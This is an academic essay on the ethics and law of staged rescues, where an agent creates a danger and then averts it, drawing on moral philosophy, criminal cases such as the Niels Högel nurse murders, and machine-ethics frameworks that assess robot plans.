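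Another approach starts from the potential victims. *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh, 2020) describes a view on which people who are not currently under threat have a special status that others must respect. This status would protect the stranger on the road. In Two Buttons, it seems to protect the five, who are now safe, and so to forbid pressing button 2. But the one was also safe until the agent pressed button 1, and it is hard to accept that she weakened his claim by wronging him. Since she has endangered all six, each has a claim on her. Perhaps these claims balance and she should save the greater number, but nobody has shown this.

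An ordinary staged rescue is much easier to judge, because catching the weight removes one danger without creating another. By both Hanna's reasoning and Unruh's, the agent must catch it. The case becomes hard again when the rescue moves the danger to someone else, as when a firefighter who has set a house alight can save it only by letting the fire spread next door.

Unruh adds a third button, which the agent can press in advance to disable button 2. If she ought to undo her wrong, she presumably also ought to stay able to undo it. By the same reasoning, a robot that has dropped a weight must not switch off its arm, and a swimming teacher who has let go of a pupil must not walk away from the pool. If either did so, the fact that a rescue had become impossible would be a poor excuse for not attempting one.

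### Is the robot merely inactive?

A robot that opens its hand and lets an object fall on someone does harm, although Calvin's remark that only gravity is at work after the drop suggests otherwise. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019) discusses a similar case. Sue removes a rock that is holding a cart at the top of a hill, and the cart rolls down and injures Bill. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland hold that Sue does the harm, even though she only releases the cart's stored energy, because an unbroken causal process leads from her action to the injury. Such a process also leads from the robot's opening its hand to the injury that follows.

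Calvin might reply that the robot is at least inactive while the weight is falling. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, describes Woollard's test for such cases. An agent does harm if a fact about its behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, and only substantial facts can be part of that sequence. A fact is substantial if it is positive, or if it is negative but contrary to what we normally take for granted. The robot's release of the weight is a positive fact, but its failure to catch the weight is a negative one, so under this test that failure normally counts as allowing harm.

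But a failure to act may sometimes do harm rather than merely allow it. An actor who doesn't turn up for a performance harms his audience, because everyone takes it for granted that he will appear. A robot that has caught the weight every morning for a year might likewise do harm if it misses. Blair objects to making the distinction between doing and allowing harm depend on what people expect. He imagines a war in which bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air are so common that they surprise nobody. Someone who sets one off still does harm to the people who suffocate. Similarly, a robot shouldn't be able to turn doing harm into allowing it by missing so often that nobody expects a catch.

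We can avoid this difficulty by looking at the robot's conduct as a whole. The drop isn't a killing at first, because the man might still escape unhurt, and failing to catch the weight, taken alone, only lets him die. But when the weight lands, the man dies because the robot dropped it. The robot has then killed him without needing to do anything further, just as the poisoner has killed her victim once he drinks the tea.

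Defendants have used arguments like Calvin's in court. In *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, Weinrib (1980) compares a driver who doesn't brake in time and hits a pedestrian with a person who refuses to throw a rope to someone drowning. Both fail to do something that would have prevented the harm, but only the driver had earlier helped to create the danger. Lawyers call failures like the driver's "pseudo-nonfeasance" because they only look like failures to help.

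In *Newton v Ellis* (1855), a man dug a hole in a highway and left it unlit, and someone driving a carriage past it at night was injured. The digger argued that the complaint was really about the missing light, which would have made him no more responsible than anyone else who hadn't put a light there. The court treated digging the hole and failing to light it as one complex act. Weinrib recommends asking whether the risk, rather than the injury, would have existed without the defendant. The drowning person would have been at risk anyway, but the weight would not have been falling towards the man if the robot had left it alone.

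### The duty in law

Under English law, a stranger generally has no duty to save someone from drowning, but a person who created the danger does. The leading case is *R v Miller* (1983). James Miller was squatting in a house in Birmingham and fell asleep while smoking. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Miller hadn't meant to start a fire, but once he realised what he had done, he had to do what he could to deal with it, such as calling the fire brigade.

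Lawyers disagreed about how to explain the conviction, much as philosophers disagree about the teapot. Some saw one continuous act that began with the cigarette, and others saw an omission by someone who had a duty to act. Lord Diplock thought both theories led to the same result but preferred the second because it was easier to explain to a jury.

*R v Evans* (2009) extended this reasoning to a death. Gemma Evans gave heroin to her sixteen-year-old half-sister, who injected it herself and showed signs of an overdose. Evans stayed with her but didn't call for help, because she feared getting into trouble, and the girl died. The Court of Appeal upheld Evans's conviction for gross negligence manslaughter. It held that someone who creates or contributes to a situation, and knows or ought to know that it has become life-threatening, must normally take reasonable steps to save the other person.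 The duty therefore applies even if the agent fails to notice an obvious danger or the victim shares the blame for it.

American civil law has a similar rule in section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow. A person whose conduct creates a continuing risk of the kind of physical harm typical of that conduct must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, even if the conduct wasn't wrongful. For example, if a car breaks down on a dark road through no fault of the driver, the driver must still try to warn other traffic if the car is left there.

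German criminal law distinguishes more sharply between bystanders and people who made the danger. Anyone who fails to give reasonable help in an emergency can be imprisoned for up to one year, but someone whose earlier conduct endangered the victim can be guilty of homicide for knowingly letting him die. Courts usually require the earlier conduct to have breached a duty, so a person who injures an attacker in justified self-defence doesn't normally have this stronger duty to rescue him. A court may reduce the sentence because the crime was an omission, which suggests that German lawmakers also saw a difference between letting harm happen and causing it by a direct act.

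### How much must the agent bear?

The case of a child drowning in a pond gives a rough range for how much a staged rescuer must sacrifice. A bystander needn't die to save her, but nobody may push her in even to save his own life. According to Blair's description of Woollard's book, even a bystander might have to accept a broken arm to save the child. A staged rescuer must therefore accept at least that much. If his letting her drown would be as bad as pushing her in, he may have to accept death.

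Barry and Øverland offer a way to place the staged rescuer within this range. They hold that people who contribute to a danger must bear a greater burden to protect the person under threat than people who merely allow it. How much greater depends on how much control they had over whether their conduct would burden others. A robot whose grip slips has little of this control, while a staged rescuer has nearly as much as anyone could, since he chooses the victim and the moment.

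An agent who created the danger on purpose may also have to accept more risk in the rescue. In *The Ends of Harm* (2011), Victor Tadros justifies punishment by the duties that offenders owe to their victims. He argues that someone who wrongly threatens another person must avert the threat even if this requires a considerable sacrifice, and that others may sometimes force him to make it. So a man who pushed a child into a river in order to be seen saving her may have to swim out even when the current is too strong for us to ask it of a bystander. Someone has to bear the danger, and it seems fairer for him to bear it than for the child.

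This is compatible with Unruh's claim that the agent must save her victims first whether she poisoned the tea maliciously or carelessly. She must do so even if the teapot was the only safe place to hide the poison from a murderer. An agent can have this duty without being at fault, and still have to make greater sacrifices if it is at fault.

An agent that saves its own victim first may also leave strangers to die. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a version of the pond case with five strangers instead of two, and says it is still intuitive to warn the victim. If that is right, one of the agent's own victims counts for more than five other people. Unruh also considers an agent who isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in a pot of tea that five people will drink, and who could instead save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks the agent may go back for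 the tea even if she is only 75 per cent sure that it contains arsenic. On a simple calculation with a weight of five to one, she should go back whenever the chance of arsenic is above one in five. Few people would still calculate this way if a thousand strangers were drowning, so the extra weight must have a limit, though the intuitions don't show what it is.

### After the rescue

Suppose the robot catches the weight and the man is unhurt. It should tell him what it did, since he can't demand an apology or choose a safer bench if he thinks the weight fell by accident. The truth may frighten a man who noticed nothing, which may be a reason to choose the moment carefully or, if the person endangered was a small child, to tell a parent instead. But an agent that could lose its reputation by confessing is a poor judge of whether silence is kinder.

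In *Non-Compensable Harms*, Karhu mentions several things a wrongdoer might owe besides compensation, such as an apology and a commitment not to repeat the offence. Both make sense even when the rescue has prevented all injury. The commitment is especially important if the agent gained from the rescue.

Compensation depends on how much worse off the victim is than he would have been without the wrong. If the robot catches the weight before it hits the man, it might owe him something for his fright and a lost afternoon's work. If it breaks his wrist while pushing him clear, it also owes him for the wrist. A passing robot that broke his wrist while saving him from a weight that someone else had dropped would normally owe him nothing, if it had taken reasonable care.

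When the rescue fails, compensation can have a perverse result. In Karhu's example, Jones owes Smith medical bills and lost wages if he breaks Smith's finger. If Jones kills Smith, he can't compensate him, so he seems to owe him nothing, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Saul Smilansky regards such cases as a paradox of morality. A robot that had already injured someone would likewise have a reason to let the next weight land on him.

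Karhu's solution is a second duty, which Jones doesn't owe to Smith in particular. By killing Smith, Jones made the world worse, so he must do good elsewhere in proportion to the harm he can't make up to Smith, perhaps by volunteering for years. A wrongdoer whose victim is still alive can't do this instead of compensating the victim, because the two duties are separate. Karhu admits that a rich murderer might fulfil the second duty easily, since saving a life in a very poor country may cost only several thousand pounds. He replies that ordinary compensation is also easier for the rich, and that the fault lies in the unequal distribution of wealth. That explains why the result is unfair, but it will hardly satisfy anyone who thinks a murderer should find it difficult to make amends.

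Someone who stages a rescue can still make a profit after compensating the victim. Suppose a man pushes a woman into a river, pulls her out and collects a £500 reward. He could pay for her ruined clothes and still be several hundred pounds ahead, so he should return the reward as well.

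## What is the agent to blame for when the rescue succeeds, and when it fails?

Three robots each drop a weight above a different man, intending to catch it. The first catches it. The second reaches out in time, but a worn joint locks and the man dies. The third could easily catch the weight but changes its mind, and the man dies. All three had the same plan and the same evidence when they let go. Most people would still blame the second robot more than the first, and the third most of all.

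### Luck in how things turn out

The robot that changed its mind is easy to judge, because it made another choice at T2, and that choice was terrible. The other two robots differ only in a worn joint. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in a 1976 symposium. In Nagel's best-known example, a drunk driver's car swerves onto the pavement. He has driven badly even if the pavement is empty, but if people are walking there, he kills them and will probably blame himself for the rest of his life, though he had no control over whether anyone was there.

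Two ordinary beliefs conflict here. We think people can't be more to blame because of something they didn't control. We also think a man who has killed someone has more to answer for than a man who nearly did.

Larry Alexander denies that results matter to culpability. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* he imagines Bertha, who writes to Ben that she will kill him the first time she sees him. She hopes he will draw a gun in terror when they meet, so that she can shoot him first and plead self-defence. For Alexander, whether Ben lives or dies makes no difference to how culpable she was when she sent the letter. By the same reasoning, the robot with the jammed arm is no more culpable than the robot that made its catch. (On the last act view, perhaps neither is culpable at all.)

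The alternative can look odd, as David Lewis showed in *The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). He imagined courts that make attempted murderers draw lots, with a chance of losing that matches the risk they imposed, and that punish only the losers in full. Punishing killers more than people who tried and failed has much the same effect, because whether the victim dies determines who is punished in full. Lewis wasn't sure that the lottery would be unjust, because offenders who imposed the same risk would face the same odds.

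Michael Moore defends the view that results matter to blame. He points out that luck also affects our choices, because nobody controls their upbringing, temperament or the temptations they meet. If a lack of control cancelled blame for results, it would cancel blame for choices too, and nobody would be to blame for anything. One can reply that control comes in degrees. The robot had a good deal of control over whether to let go, but none over the joint once the weight was falling.

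Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much someone is to blame from how many things he is to blame for, which lets us keep most of both beliefs. The two robots may be equally blameworthy, although one is also to blame for a death. This seems right for a staged rescue, because it explains why the robot with the jammed arm has to answer to the dead man's family and why a lucky catch is no reason to think better of the other robot.

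Outcomes can also mislead us about the size of the risk. People tend to assume that the robot was careless if they hear that the man died, and skilful if they hear that he lived. The maintenance records are better evidence of what either robot should have known.

### Crimes that need no injury

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have partly copied, makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. The maximum sentence is one year. If the victim dies, the same recklessness is manslaughter, with a maximum of ten years. So if a man dropped the weight knowing that his grip sometimes failed, whether it held that day could make a nine-year difference to his maximum sentence. Luck matters less for attempted crimes, because the Code grades most attempts as seriously as the completed offence.

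The Code covers conduct that "places or may place" a person in danger. That helps prosecutors answer a defendant who claims there was no danger because he was always going to make the catch.

Arson laws can also cover danger to people. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, cites an Alaskan statute under which a fire-setter is guilty of arson if he recklessly puts someone, such as a firefighter or a camper, in danger of serious injury. He also cites a Model Penal Code offence for people who start a fire, know that it threatens lives and take no reasonable steps to put it out. A volunteer firefighter who sets fire to a barn and then fights the fire with his crew avoids the second charge, but he can still be guilty of the first even if the crew returns unharmed.

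Article 129 of the Swiss Criminal Code comes closest to describing a staged rescue. It sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for anyone who unscrupulously puts another person in immediate danger of death. Swiss courts require the offender to intend the danger. If he also accepted that the victim might die, they can treat the case as an attempted killing instead. Germany has no such general offence, only specific ones covering areas such as fires and road traffic. Someone in Germany who dropped a weight over a stranger, sincerely and reasonably trusted himself to catch it, and did catch it might have committed no crime against the stranger's life.

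### Does a planned rescue count as turning back?

If a man poisons his wife's tea, regrets it and gives her the antidote in time, many legal systems will not punish him for attempted murder. Section 5.01(4) of the Model Penal Code gives him a defence if he prevented the crime in a way that shows "a complete and voluntary renunciation of his criminal purpose". Section 24 of the German Criminal Code likewise exempts anyone who voluntarily prevents the completion of the offence from punishment for the attempt. One reason for these rules is that they give offenders a motive to stop, and German lawyers have long compared the exemption to a golden bridge by which an offender can retreat. Another is that someone who voluntarily turns back seems less dangerous and less deserving of punishment than someone who completes the crime.

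The staged rescuer also prevents the death, but he planned to do so all along. Under the American rule he usually doesn't need to be released from liability, because attempted murder under the Code requires that he aim to cause the death or believe that his act will cause it without his doing anything more. Someone who drops a weight and means to catch it satisfies neither condition. He also has no purpose of killing to renounce, so a court could reasonably refuse to treat his catch as a change of heart.

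German law is more lenient towards him, perhaps by accident. In Germany a person can be guilty of attempted killing if he merely accepted that the victim might die. If a man drops the weight in that frame of mind and then catches it as planned, section 24 releases him from punishment for the attempt, because he voluntarily prevented the death. A 1993 decision by the Federal Court of Justice also suggests that he needn't have changed his mind. A man had stabbed someone to teach him a lesson, accepting that the victim might die, and stopped only because he thought he had made his point. The court held that he could still claim the release.

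There is an argument for treating the planned rescuer the same way. At T2 the person under the weight needs the agent to have every possible reason to save him, and the agent has one fewer if he will be punished for attempted murder whatever happens. But a rescuer who staged the danger for applause already has a strong reason to make the catch. The golden bridge is meant to bring back people who have already turned to crime, and he planned to use it from the start. If the rescue cancelled all his liability, he could drop a weight every week and walk free each time. The American rule would prevent this, because it doesn't count a renunciation as complete if the offender merely postpones the crime or moves on to a similar victim.

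The sensible solution is to let the catch remove the charge of attempted killing and nothing else. German law already works this way for injuries, since section 24 doesn't release an offender from a crime he has already completed. A nurse who stops a patient's heart and restarts it has still injured the patient. Under a separate rule for arson, a German court may reduce or waive the punishment of someone who voluntarily puts out his own fire before it does substantial damage. This rule seems to cover a firefighter who lights a shed in order to put it out. But because the court has a choice, it can be lenient with an arsonist who panics and fetches a hose, and refuse leniency to a firefighter who planned to put the fire out all along.

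### Niels Högel

Niels Högel, a nurse, stopped patients' hearts in two German hospitals for years so that he could try to revive them. Investigators concluded that he wanted to impress his colleagues, according to DW's *Nurse accused of dozens of murders apologizes* (2018). He also enjoyed being able to resuscitate people, and sometimes he succeeded. At least 87 of his patients died, according to the Associated Press' *German nurse who murdered 87 patients given life sentence* (2019).

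It matters whether the nurse was really trying to save his patients. Reuters' *German nurse who killed 85 patients gets life in prison* (2019) describes him as playing the hero "by appearing to struggle to revive them", which could mean he was only pretending. If so, these were simply murders followed by staged rescues. But some patients survived, so at least some of the attempts were probably genuine.

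WHDH's *Germany nurse convicted of killing 85 patients loses appeal* reports that Högel worked in Oldenburg from 1999 to 2002 and in nearby Delmenhorst from 2003 to 2005. His first hospital gave him a clean reference when he left, according to KCUR's *Former German Nurse Guilty Of Killing 85 Patients In Serial Murder Case* (2019). In 2005 a colleague in Delmenhorst caught him tampering with a patient's treatment. The courts were slow to grasp the scale of what he had done. In 2006 the regional court in Oldenburg sentenced him to five years for attempted manslaughter. In 2008, after a successful appeal, it sentenced him to seven and a half years for attempted murder. In 2015 it sentenced him to life for two murders and two attempted murders.

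The last trial covered 100 more deaths. Högel confessed to many of them and said he couldn't remember others. Prosecutors asked the court to find him guilty of 97 murders, while his lawyers conceded 55 murders and 14 attempts, according to 1815.ch's *Ex-Pfleger muss lebenslang ins Gefängnis*. In June 2019 the court convicted him of 85 murders. Hillenkamp's *Serientötungen im Krankenhaus* counts 31 of these in Oldenburg and 54 in Delmenhorst. The court also found that his guilt was particularly grave, which all but rules out release after the usual 15 years. The Federal Court of Justice rejected his appeal in 2020, as LBC's *Nurse convicted of killing 85 patients in Germany loses appeal* (2020) reports.

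Högel sometimes succeeded in reviving patients, but Hillenkamp notes that only a few of the cases against him were for attempted murder. Section 24 may have protected him in some of the cases where he revived the patient, but a simpler explanation is the lack of evidence. Investigators exhumed more than 130 bodies and found traces of drugs years later, whereas a patient who recovered and went home left no such evidence. The patients he harmed and then revived are therefore largely missing from the record.

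### From a wish to save to an intent to kill

In Germany a murder conviction requires intent to kill, so the Oldenburg court could not convict Högel of murder merely for taking terrible risks. But conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) is enough. Someone has it if he sees that his act may cause a death and accepts that possibility. If he sees the possibility but earnestly trusts, rather than vaguely hopes, that nobody will die, he is only consciously negligent.

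This contrast between trust and hope was an issue in BGH (2007), a Federal Court of Justice judgment on an appeal from Oldenburg about an attack on an unconscious patient. German courts publish judgments without defendants' names, but the date and the lower court match Högel's first case.

Someone who wishes to save a patient can still have conditional intent to kill him. An intensive care nurse like Högel knows that an overdose that stops a gravely ill person's heart may kill him. Högel had also watched patients die after earlier injections, so he knew that his skill often wasn't enough to save them. He kept injecting people anyway. Even if he hoped to save each patient, he was prepared to let one die for another chance to show his skill.

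His disappointment at each death is no defence. The Federal Court of Justice addressed this point in 1955, in the case of two men who planned to rob an acquaintance. They first decided against choking him with a leather strap because it might kill him, and took a sandbag instead. When the sandbag failed, they used the strap, and he died. The court upheld their murder convictions. They had very much wanted him to live, but they wanted his property more and accepted the danger they had earlier tried to avoid.

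A defendant's claim that he earnestly trusted his victims would survive is harder to believe when he has repeated the act. Suppose a nurse revives nine in ten of the patients he injects. He might earnestly trust that the next one will live. But the chance that 20 injections will kill nobody is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so he can't earnestly trust that *none* of them will die. A court has to judge each injection separately, and he could say that he felt confident every time, as some gamblers do. But after several deaths, a court may reasonably call that confidence a vague hope.

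The timing of the intent also matters. In March 2019, DW reported, a court again sentenced two men to life for killing a pensioner in an illegal car race. Germany's top court had overturned their first murder verdicts the year before, partly because the trial court had found intent only from the moment the drivers entered the junction, when they could no longer avoid the crash. For the intent to count, an agent must accept the death while it can still affect what happens. In a staged rescue, that means either at T1 or later, before T2 has passed. A robot that drops the weight in good faith and then decides not to catch it forms its intent in time, because it can still save the man and has a duty to do so.

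A person can act with conditional intent whether or not they wish to save the victim. In 2023 a Munich court convicted another nurse of murder for giving patients sedatives, in a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's legal database. He had reportedly wanted a quiet shift. His motive was quite different from Högel's, but both men treated something trivial as more important than their patients' lives.

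Both of them also deceived the people who could have intervened. German law treats a killing as murder rather than manslaughter if the killer acted treacherously, which normally means exploiting the victim's lack of suspicion. An unconscious patient can't suspect anything, but the BGH and the Munich court both held that a killer can still be treacherous if he exploits the trust of someone who is ready to protect the patient. The Munich judges counted the other nurses on the ward among these protectors. A carer who stages a rescue needs his colleagues' trust both to be left alone with the patient and to be admired afterwards.

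We can distinguish intending a danger from intending the death it risks by asking what would make the plan fail. The North Carolina firefighter who set a family's house alight needed them to be in danger, and his plan failed if they died. Someone who wants an inheritance needs the death itself. Most staged rescuers are like the firefighter, so they don't aim to kill, but they aren't necessarily just careless either. Under German law, the result can depend heavily on their attitude to the possible death.

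| What the agent thinks at T1 | If the rescue succeeds | If the victim dies |
|---|---|---|
| Earnestly trusts that the victim will live | Often no crime, unless a specific endangerment offence applies | Negligent killing, up to five years |
| Accepts that the victim may die | Attempted killing, unless the voluntary rescue brings a release | Manslaughter, normally at least five years, or murder, with a life sentence |

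An injection is also a deliberate injury, so even a nurse who sincerely trusted his own skill would normally face at least three years in prison if the patient died.

This makes a great deal depend on the difference between trust and acceptance, which nobody can observe. Like the last act view, it can also favour the conceited, since a man who has never doubted his grip may get a lighter sentence than a conscientious one who worries about it. And accepting a risk of death isn't always blameworthy. A surgeon who knows that one patient in ten dies during a certain operation accepts that hers may, but she operates for the patient's good and with his consent. An agent who accepts such a risk knowingly puts a life at stake, but to judge how bad that is, we also need to know how large the risk was and why the agent took it, and few reasons could be worse than Högel's.

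### When the rescue harms someone else

Some rescues succeed by harming someone else. In Alexander's main example, Alice despises Ben and wants to flood his farm. She blows up a dam by remote control while standing beside a valve that can divert the water onto his land. If she doesn't turn the valve, the water will flood a town and kill people. She turns it, which saves the town and floods Ben's farm. When prosecutors charge her with destroying his property, she claims necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm.

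Alexander thinks we can solve the puzzle by judging Alice's conduct at each time separately. At T2 she was right to turn the valve, and arguably had to, since she had put the town in danger. At T1 she deliberately created a threat to Ben's farm, and nothing she did later makes that innocent. She should therefore keep her defence for turning the valve but still be guilty because of the dam.

Alexander uses the same two-time analysis for people who arrange to have an excuse. A driver knows that he will have a seizure at two o'clock unless he takes his medicine. He wants to kill Dana, so he skips the medicine and takes her for a drive at two in a car whose only airbag is on his side. If she dies in the crash, Alexander calls the driver a murderer, even though he was unconscious during it.

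Once the dam breaks, the water will flood somebody, and Alice can only choose whom. The robot, by contrast, can still prevent all harm when it lets go of the weight. Alexander can therefore condemn Alice without giving up his last act view, but he can't so easily condemn the robot. The two-time analysis doesn't depend on that view. Someone who thinks that agents should allow for their own future failings can also ask what the agent did at T1 and at T2, and will find more to blame at T1. In Alice's case that includes endangering the town, because the valve might have stuck or she might have fainted.

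Robinson had proposed a similar analysis in 1985. His "grand schemer" starts a forest fire that threatens a town so that he can burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Robinson sees three problems with denying the schemer a defence for burning the farm. The schemer would have less reason to save the town. The farm's owner could lawfully stop him, even if people in the town would die as a result. And if a neighbour helped him burn the farm, the law would treat the neighbour as justified and the schemer as an arsonist, though both did the same thing.

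Robinson would instead allow everyone, including the schemer, to burn the farm as a firebreak, but hold the schemer liable for causing that burning, based on his act and state of mind when he lit the forest. He is guilty of destroying the farm intentionally if he meant it to burn, and recklessly if he only realised that someone might have to burn it. If he couldn't have foreseen this, he is liable only for burning the forest. Robinson compares the schemer to someone who tricks an innocent person into committing a crime, with his own later self as the innocent person.

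Section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code has a similar aim. A person who recklessly or negligently brought about the emergency loses the necessity defence for any offence that requires only recklessness or negligence. So a camper whose neglected exhaust starts a forest fire can't be guilty of intentional arson for burning a firebreak, but he may be guilty of a lesser crime. Robinson objects that the Code doesn't explain whether the camper must have been careless about the exhaust, the forest fire or the need for a firebreak. It also doesn't mention people who create the emergency on purpose, so, read literally, it seems to leave the grand schemer with a defence that the careless camper loses.

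*Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* (DeGirolami, 2009) gives a more sensible reading of the Code, in which someone who deliberately creates an emergency loses the defence to deliberate crimes. DeGirolami found that most American states with a rule on this are stricter than the Code. The most common version, modelled on New York's, denies the defence to anyone who was at fault in creating the emergency. Colorado allows it only if no conduct of the defendant's brought the emergency about. The Code's commentary mocks such a rule because it would deny the defence to a man who speeds to hospital with his wife in labour, on the grounds that he helped to make her pregnant. No state that had considered the question allowed the defence to someone who had created the emergency on purpose.

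DeGirolami defends a strict approach with a case adapted from one he argued as a prosecutor. Joe has been drinking, and his girlfriend Jane is bleeding heavily from the head. She says he stabbed her with a broken bottle, and he says she fell. He can't find a phone and a neighbour can't help, so he drives her to hospital drunk. He is charged with drunk driving and pleads necessity.

Under Robinson's approach, Joe should have the defence even if he stabbed Jane, although he would also be guilty of the stabbing. DeGirolami objects that calling an act justified means approving of it, and that a person has to earn that approval. On this view, driving Jane to hospital was the right thing to do, but someone who had stabbed her doesn't deserve the same verdict as a passer-by who drove her there. DeGirolami also finds it inconsistent to punish a grand schemer for burning a farm while insisting that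 burning it was blameless.

His own proposal is milder than most state laws. He would presume that a person who created the emergency through intentional, knowing or reckless crime has no defence. The accused could rebut the presumption with evidence that he hadn't acted in that way, that his crime hadn't directly caused the emergency, or that the harm he prevented clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he did. If he did, the prosecution would have to prove that he wasn't justified.

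Robinson has a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. He punishes the schemer for setting the forest on fire as part of a plan to have the farm burned, and that plan was culpable no matter who carried out the last step. DeGirolami's point about approval is harder to dismiss, but it seems to be more about praise than guilt. We can agree that Joe was right to drive to the hospital without admiring him for it, just as we can be glad that a robot caught the weight it dropped without thanking it. If he stabbed Jane, the court can punish him for that, but also convicting him of drunk driving would punish him for the drive to the hospital, which was a decent thing to do.

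In *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* (2008), Claire Finkelstein and Leo Katz take a wider view of contrived defences, in which the accused deliberately creates the conditions for a justification or an excuse. They ask how the parts of a plan relate to the whole, and compare such defendants with people who threaten something terrible in the hope of never having to do it. Thinking about the whole plan helps with a staged rescue, because the agent needed the catch to get what he wanted. It also explains why he shouldn't be able to use the catch as a voluntary abandonment, since he would be contriving that defence too.

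But judging the plan as a whole can't settle what the agent should do at T2. If a plan's wrongness made every part of it wrong, it would be wrong to catch the weight or to save the town. We need to be able to say that the plan was wicked and that the agent must still carry out the rescue.

Robinson's version of the two-time analysis therefore handles a staged rescue best, provided the agent's own later choices count among the risks the agent takes at T1. Suppose a firefighter sets fire to a house so that he can rescue the family, and then can reach them only by breaking down a neighbour's wall. Under the strictest state rules he has no defence for breaking the wall, and the neighbour might be entitled to stop him. Robinson would let him or anyone else break it down, but would charge him with the damage if he foresaw it when he lit the fire. DeGirolami's presumption would probably be overcome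 too, because the family's lives clearly outweigh a wall. The two approaches disagree mainly when the harms are close in weight, for example if he breaks down the wall to save a garden shed that he set on fire.

Robinson's approach has more trouble when the act at T1 is harmless in itself. He discusses a member of a militant group who walks into a rival group's public meeting, hoping that someone will attack him so that he can injure people in self-defence. DeGirolami asks what crime the man commits by entering a public place. Robinson compares the man to someone carrying tools for a burglary, whose intention can turn an ordinary act into an attempt. The same difficulty would arise with a lifeguard who suggests that a weak swimmer try the deep end, hoping to have to pull him out. Prosecutors would struggle to prove this hope unless the lifeguard had done the same thing before.

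## How do machine ethics frameworks judge a plan that endangers and then rescues?

A robot has to judge its plan for a staged rescue before it drops the weight, whereas a court judges the rescue afterwards. Researchers in machine ethics have been writing rules and formal methods for such judgements since the 1990s, and Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 machines that use them. Most of these researchers had trolley problems or household chores in mind, not staged rescues, but many frameworks are precise enough for us to work out what they imply about a simple plan to drop the weight and then catch it.

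The verdict depends mostly on how much of the plan a framework examines. Letting go of an object and catching one are both ordinary acts when judged separately. The final state is also harmless, since the man is alive and the robot is holding the weight again. A framework can detect the danger only by examining the states in between, which include a moment when the man will die unless the robot acts.

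### The First Law, with and without inaction

Calvin applies the shortened First Law to each act separately, so it permits both dropping the weight and then failing to catch it. If the law applies to the whole course of conduct, it still permits dropping the weight and catching it, but not letting it land.

The inaction clause requires the robot to catch the weight at T2, but it doesn't address creating dangers. In one respect it even makes the drop easier to defend, because a robot with the full law knows at T1 that it will have to try to catch the weight, while a robot with the shortened law can't be sure that it will choose to. With the full law, *w* is 1, so only the robot's arm can fail. For the robot that misses one weight in 100 and changes its mind once in 20 drops, the clause would cut the risk per drop from 5.95 per cent to 1 per cent.

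The clause forbids the drop only if the remaining risk counts as harm, as the ordinary robots at Hyper Base seem to assume. If the designer tolerates some risk, a robot that can catch weights reliably enough could drop them over people without breaking the law.

The robot would also need to know that its own program will obey the law at T2. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses a well-known result in computer science to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a particular instruction will ever run. In the paper's example, a robot guard must decide whether to detain an engineer whose railway switch software might one day send a train towards workers. In general, a robot searching its own software for a branch that lets the weight land would face the same problem. But the proof only rules out a method that works for all programs,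 and designers can keep a control program simple enough to check.

### "Dont-disturb" and "restore"

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) formalized part of the law for planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. They were worried about machines that do damage while following orders, such as a program that deletes irreplaceable files to free disk space. Their agent obeys two kinds of constraint on conditions that hold when it receives its command.

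- **dont-disturb(C)** requires C to hold after every action in the plan.
- **restore(C)** requires C to hold only at the end of the plan, and gives way if the goal itself conflicts with C.

Let C be "no heavy object is falling towards a person". Under dont-disturb, the robot may not drop the weight, however reliably its arm could catch it. Under restore, it may, because catching the weight makes C true again before the plan ends. Weld and Etzioni describe a small version of this plan, in which an agent cleaning a counter keeps the floor clean by catching the crumbs as they fall.

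The choice of C matters as much as the choice of constraint. If C is "the man is alive", dont-disturb permits the robot to drop the weight, because letting go doesn't kill him. It also permits the robot to stand still afterwards. Like many planning researchers at the time, Weld and Etzioni assume that nothing changes unless the agent acts. Their model therefore leaves out gravity, and a weight can't fall on anyone by itself. Under that assumption, Calvin's remark that only gravity is at work becomes a complete defence of the robot.

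When an action would break a dont-disturb constraint, the planner has four options. It can go ahead if C, the condition the constraint protects, was already false at the start. It can prevent the bad effect, for instance by waiting until nobody is under the weight. If the constraint makes an exception for a man with a net over his head, the planner can put up a net. Otherwise it must leave the action out of the plan.

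Restore is far too weak to protect a life. The planner plans the cleanup only after it has worked out how to achieve its goal, and if it can't find a way to undo a change, it drops that part of the cleanup and keeps the rest of the plan. The constraint also compares the world with its state at the latest command. If the robot drops the weight and gets a new command while the weight is in the air, the danger is part of the new starting point, and the robot no longer has to remove it. Weld and Etzioni intended restore for things like drawers and telephones, and would presumably put people under dont-disturb.

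In "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni set aside for later work the clause that forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. They thought a "vigilant" agent, one that stopped people from harming themselves, might annoy its users or spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. The robots in Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" that kept running into the gamma field to save people had much the same fault.

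### Tests for whole plans

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) includes events that the agent doesn't control, such as a weight landing. The designer gives each action and each fact a moral value, with negative values for bad ones. Several principles then determine whether a plan is permissible.

- **Do no harm** permits a plan if every harm in the final state would still be there whichever of its actions the agent had skipped.
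- **The Asimovian principle** permits a plan if no other plan would have avoided any of the harms in its final state.
- **Do no instrumental harm** permits a plan if no harm in the final state is a means to the agent's goal.
- **Double effect** requires that no action or goal is bad in itself, that some goal is good, that no harm is instrumental, and that the final state contains more good than bad.

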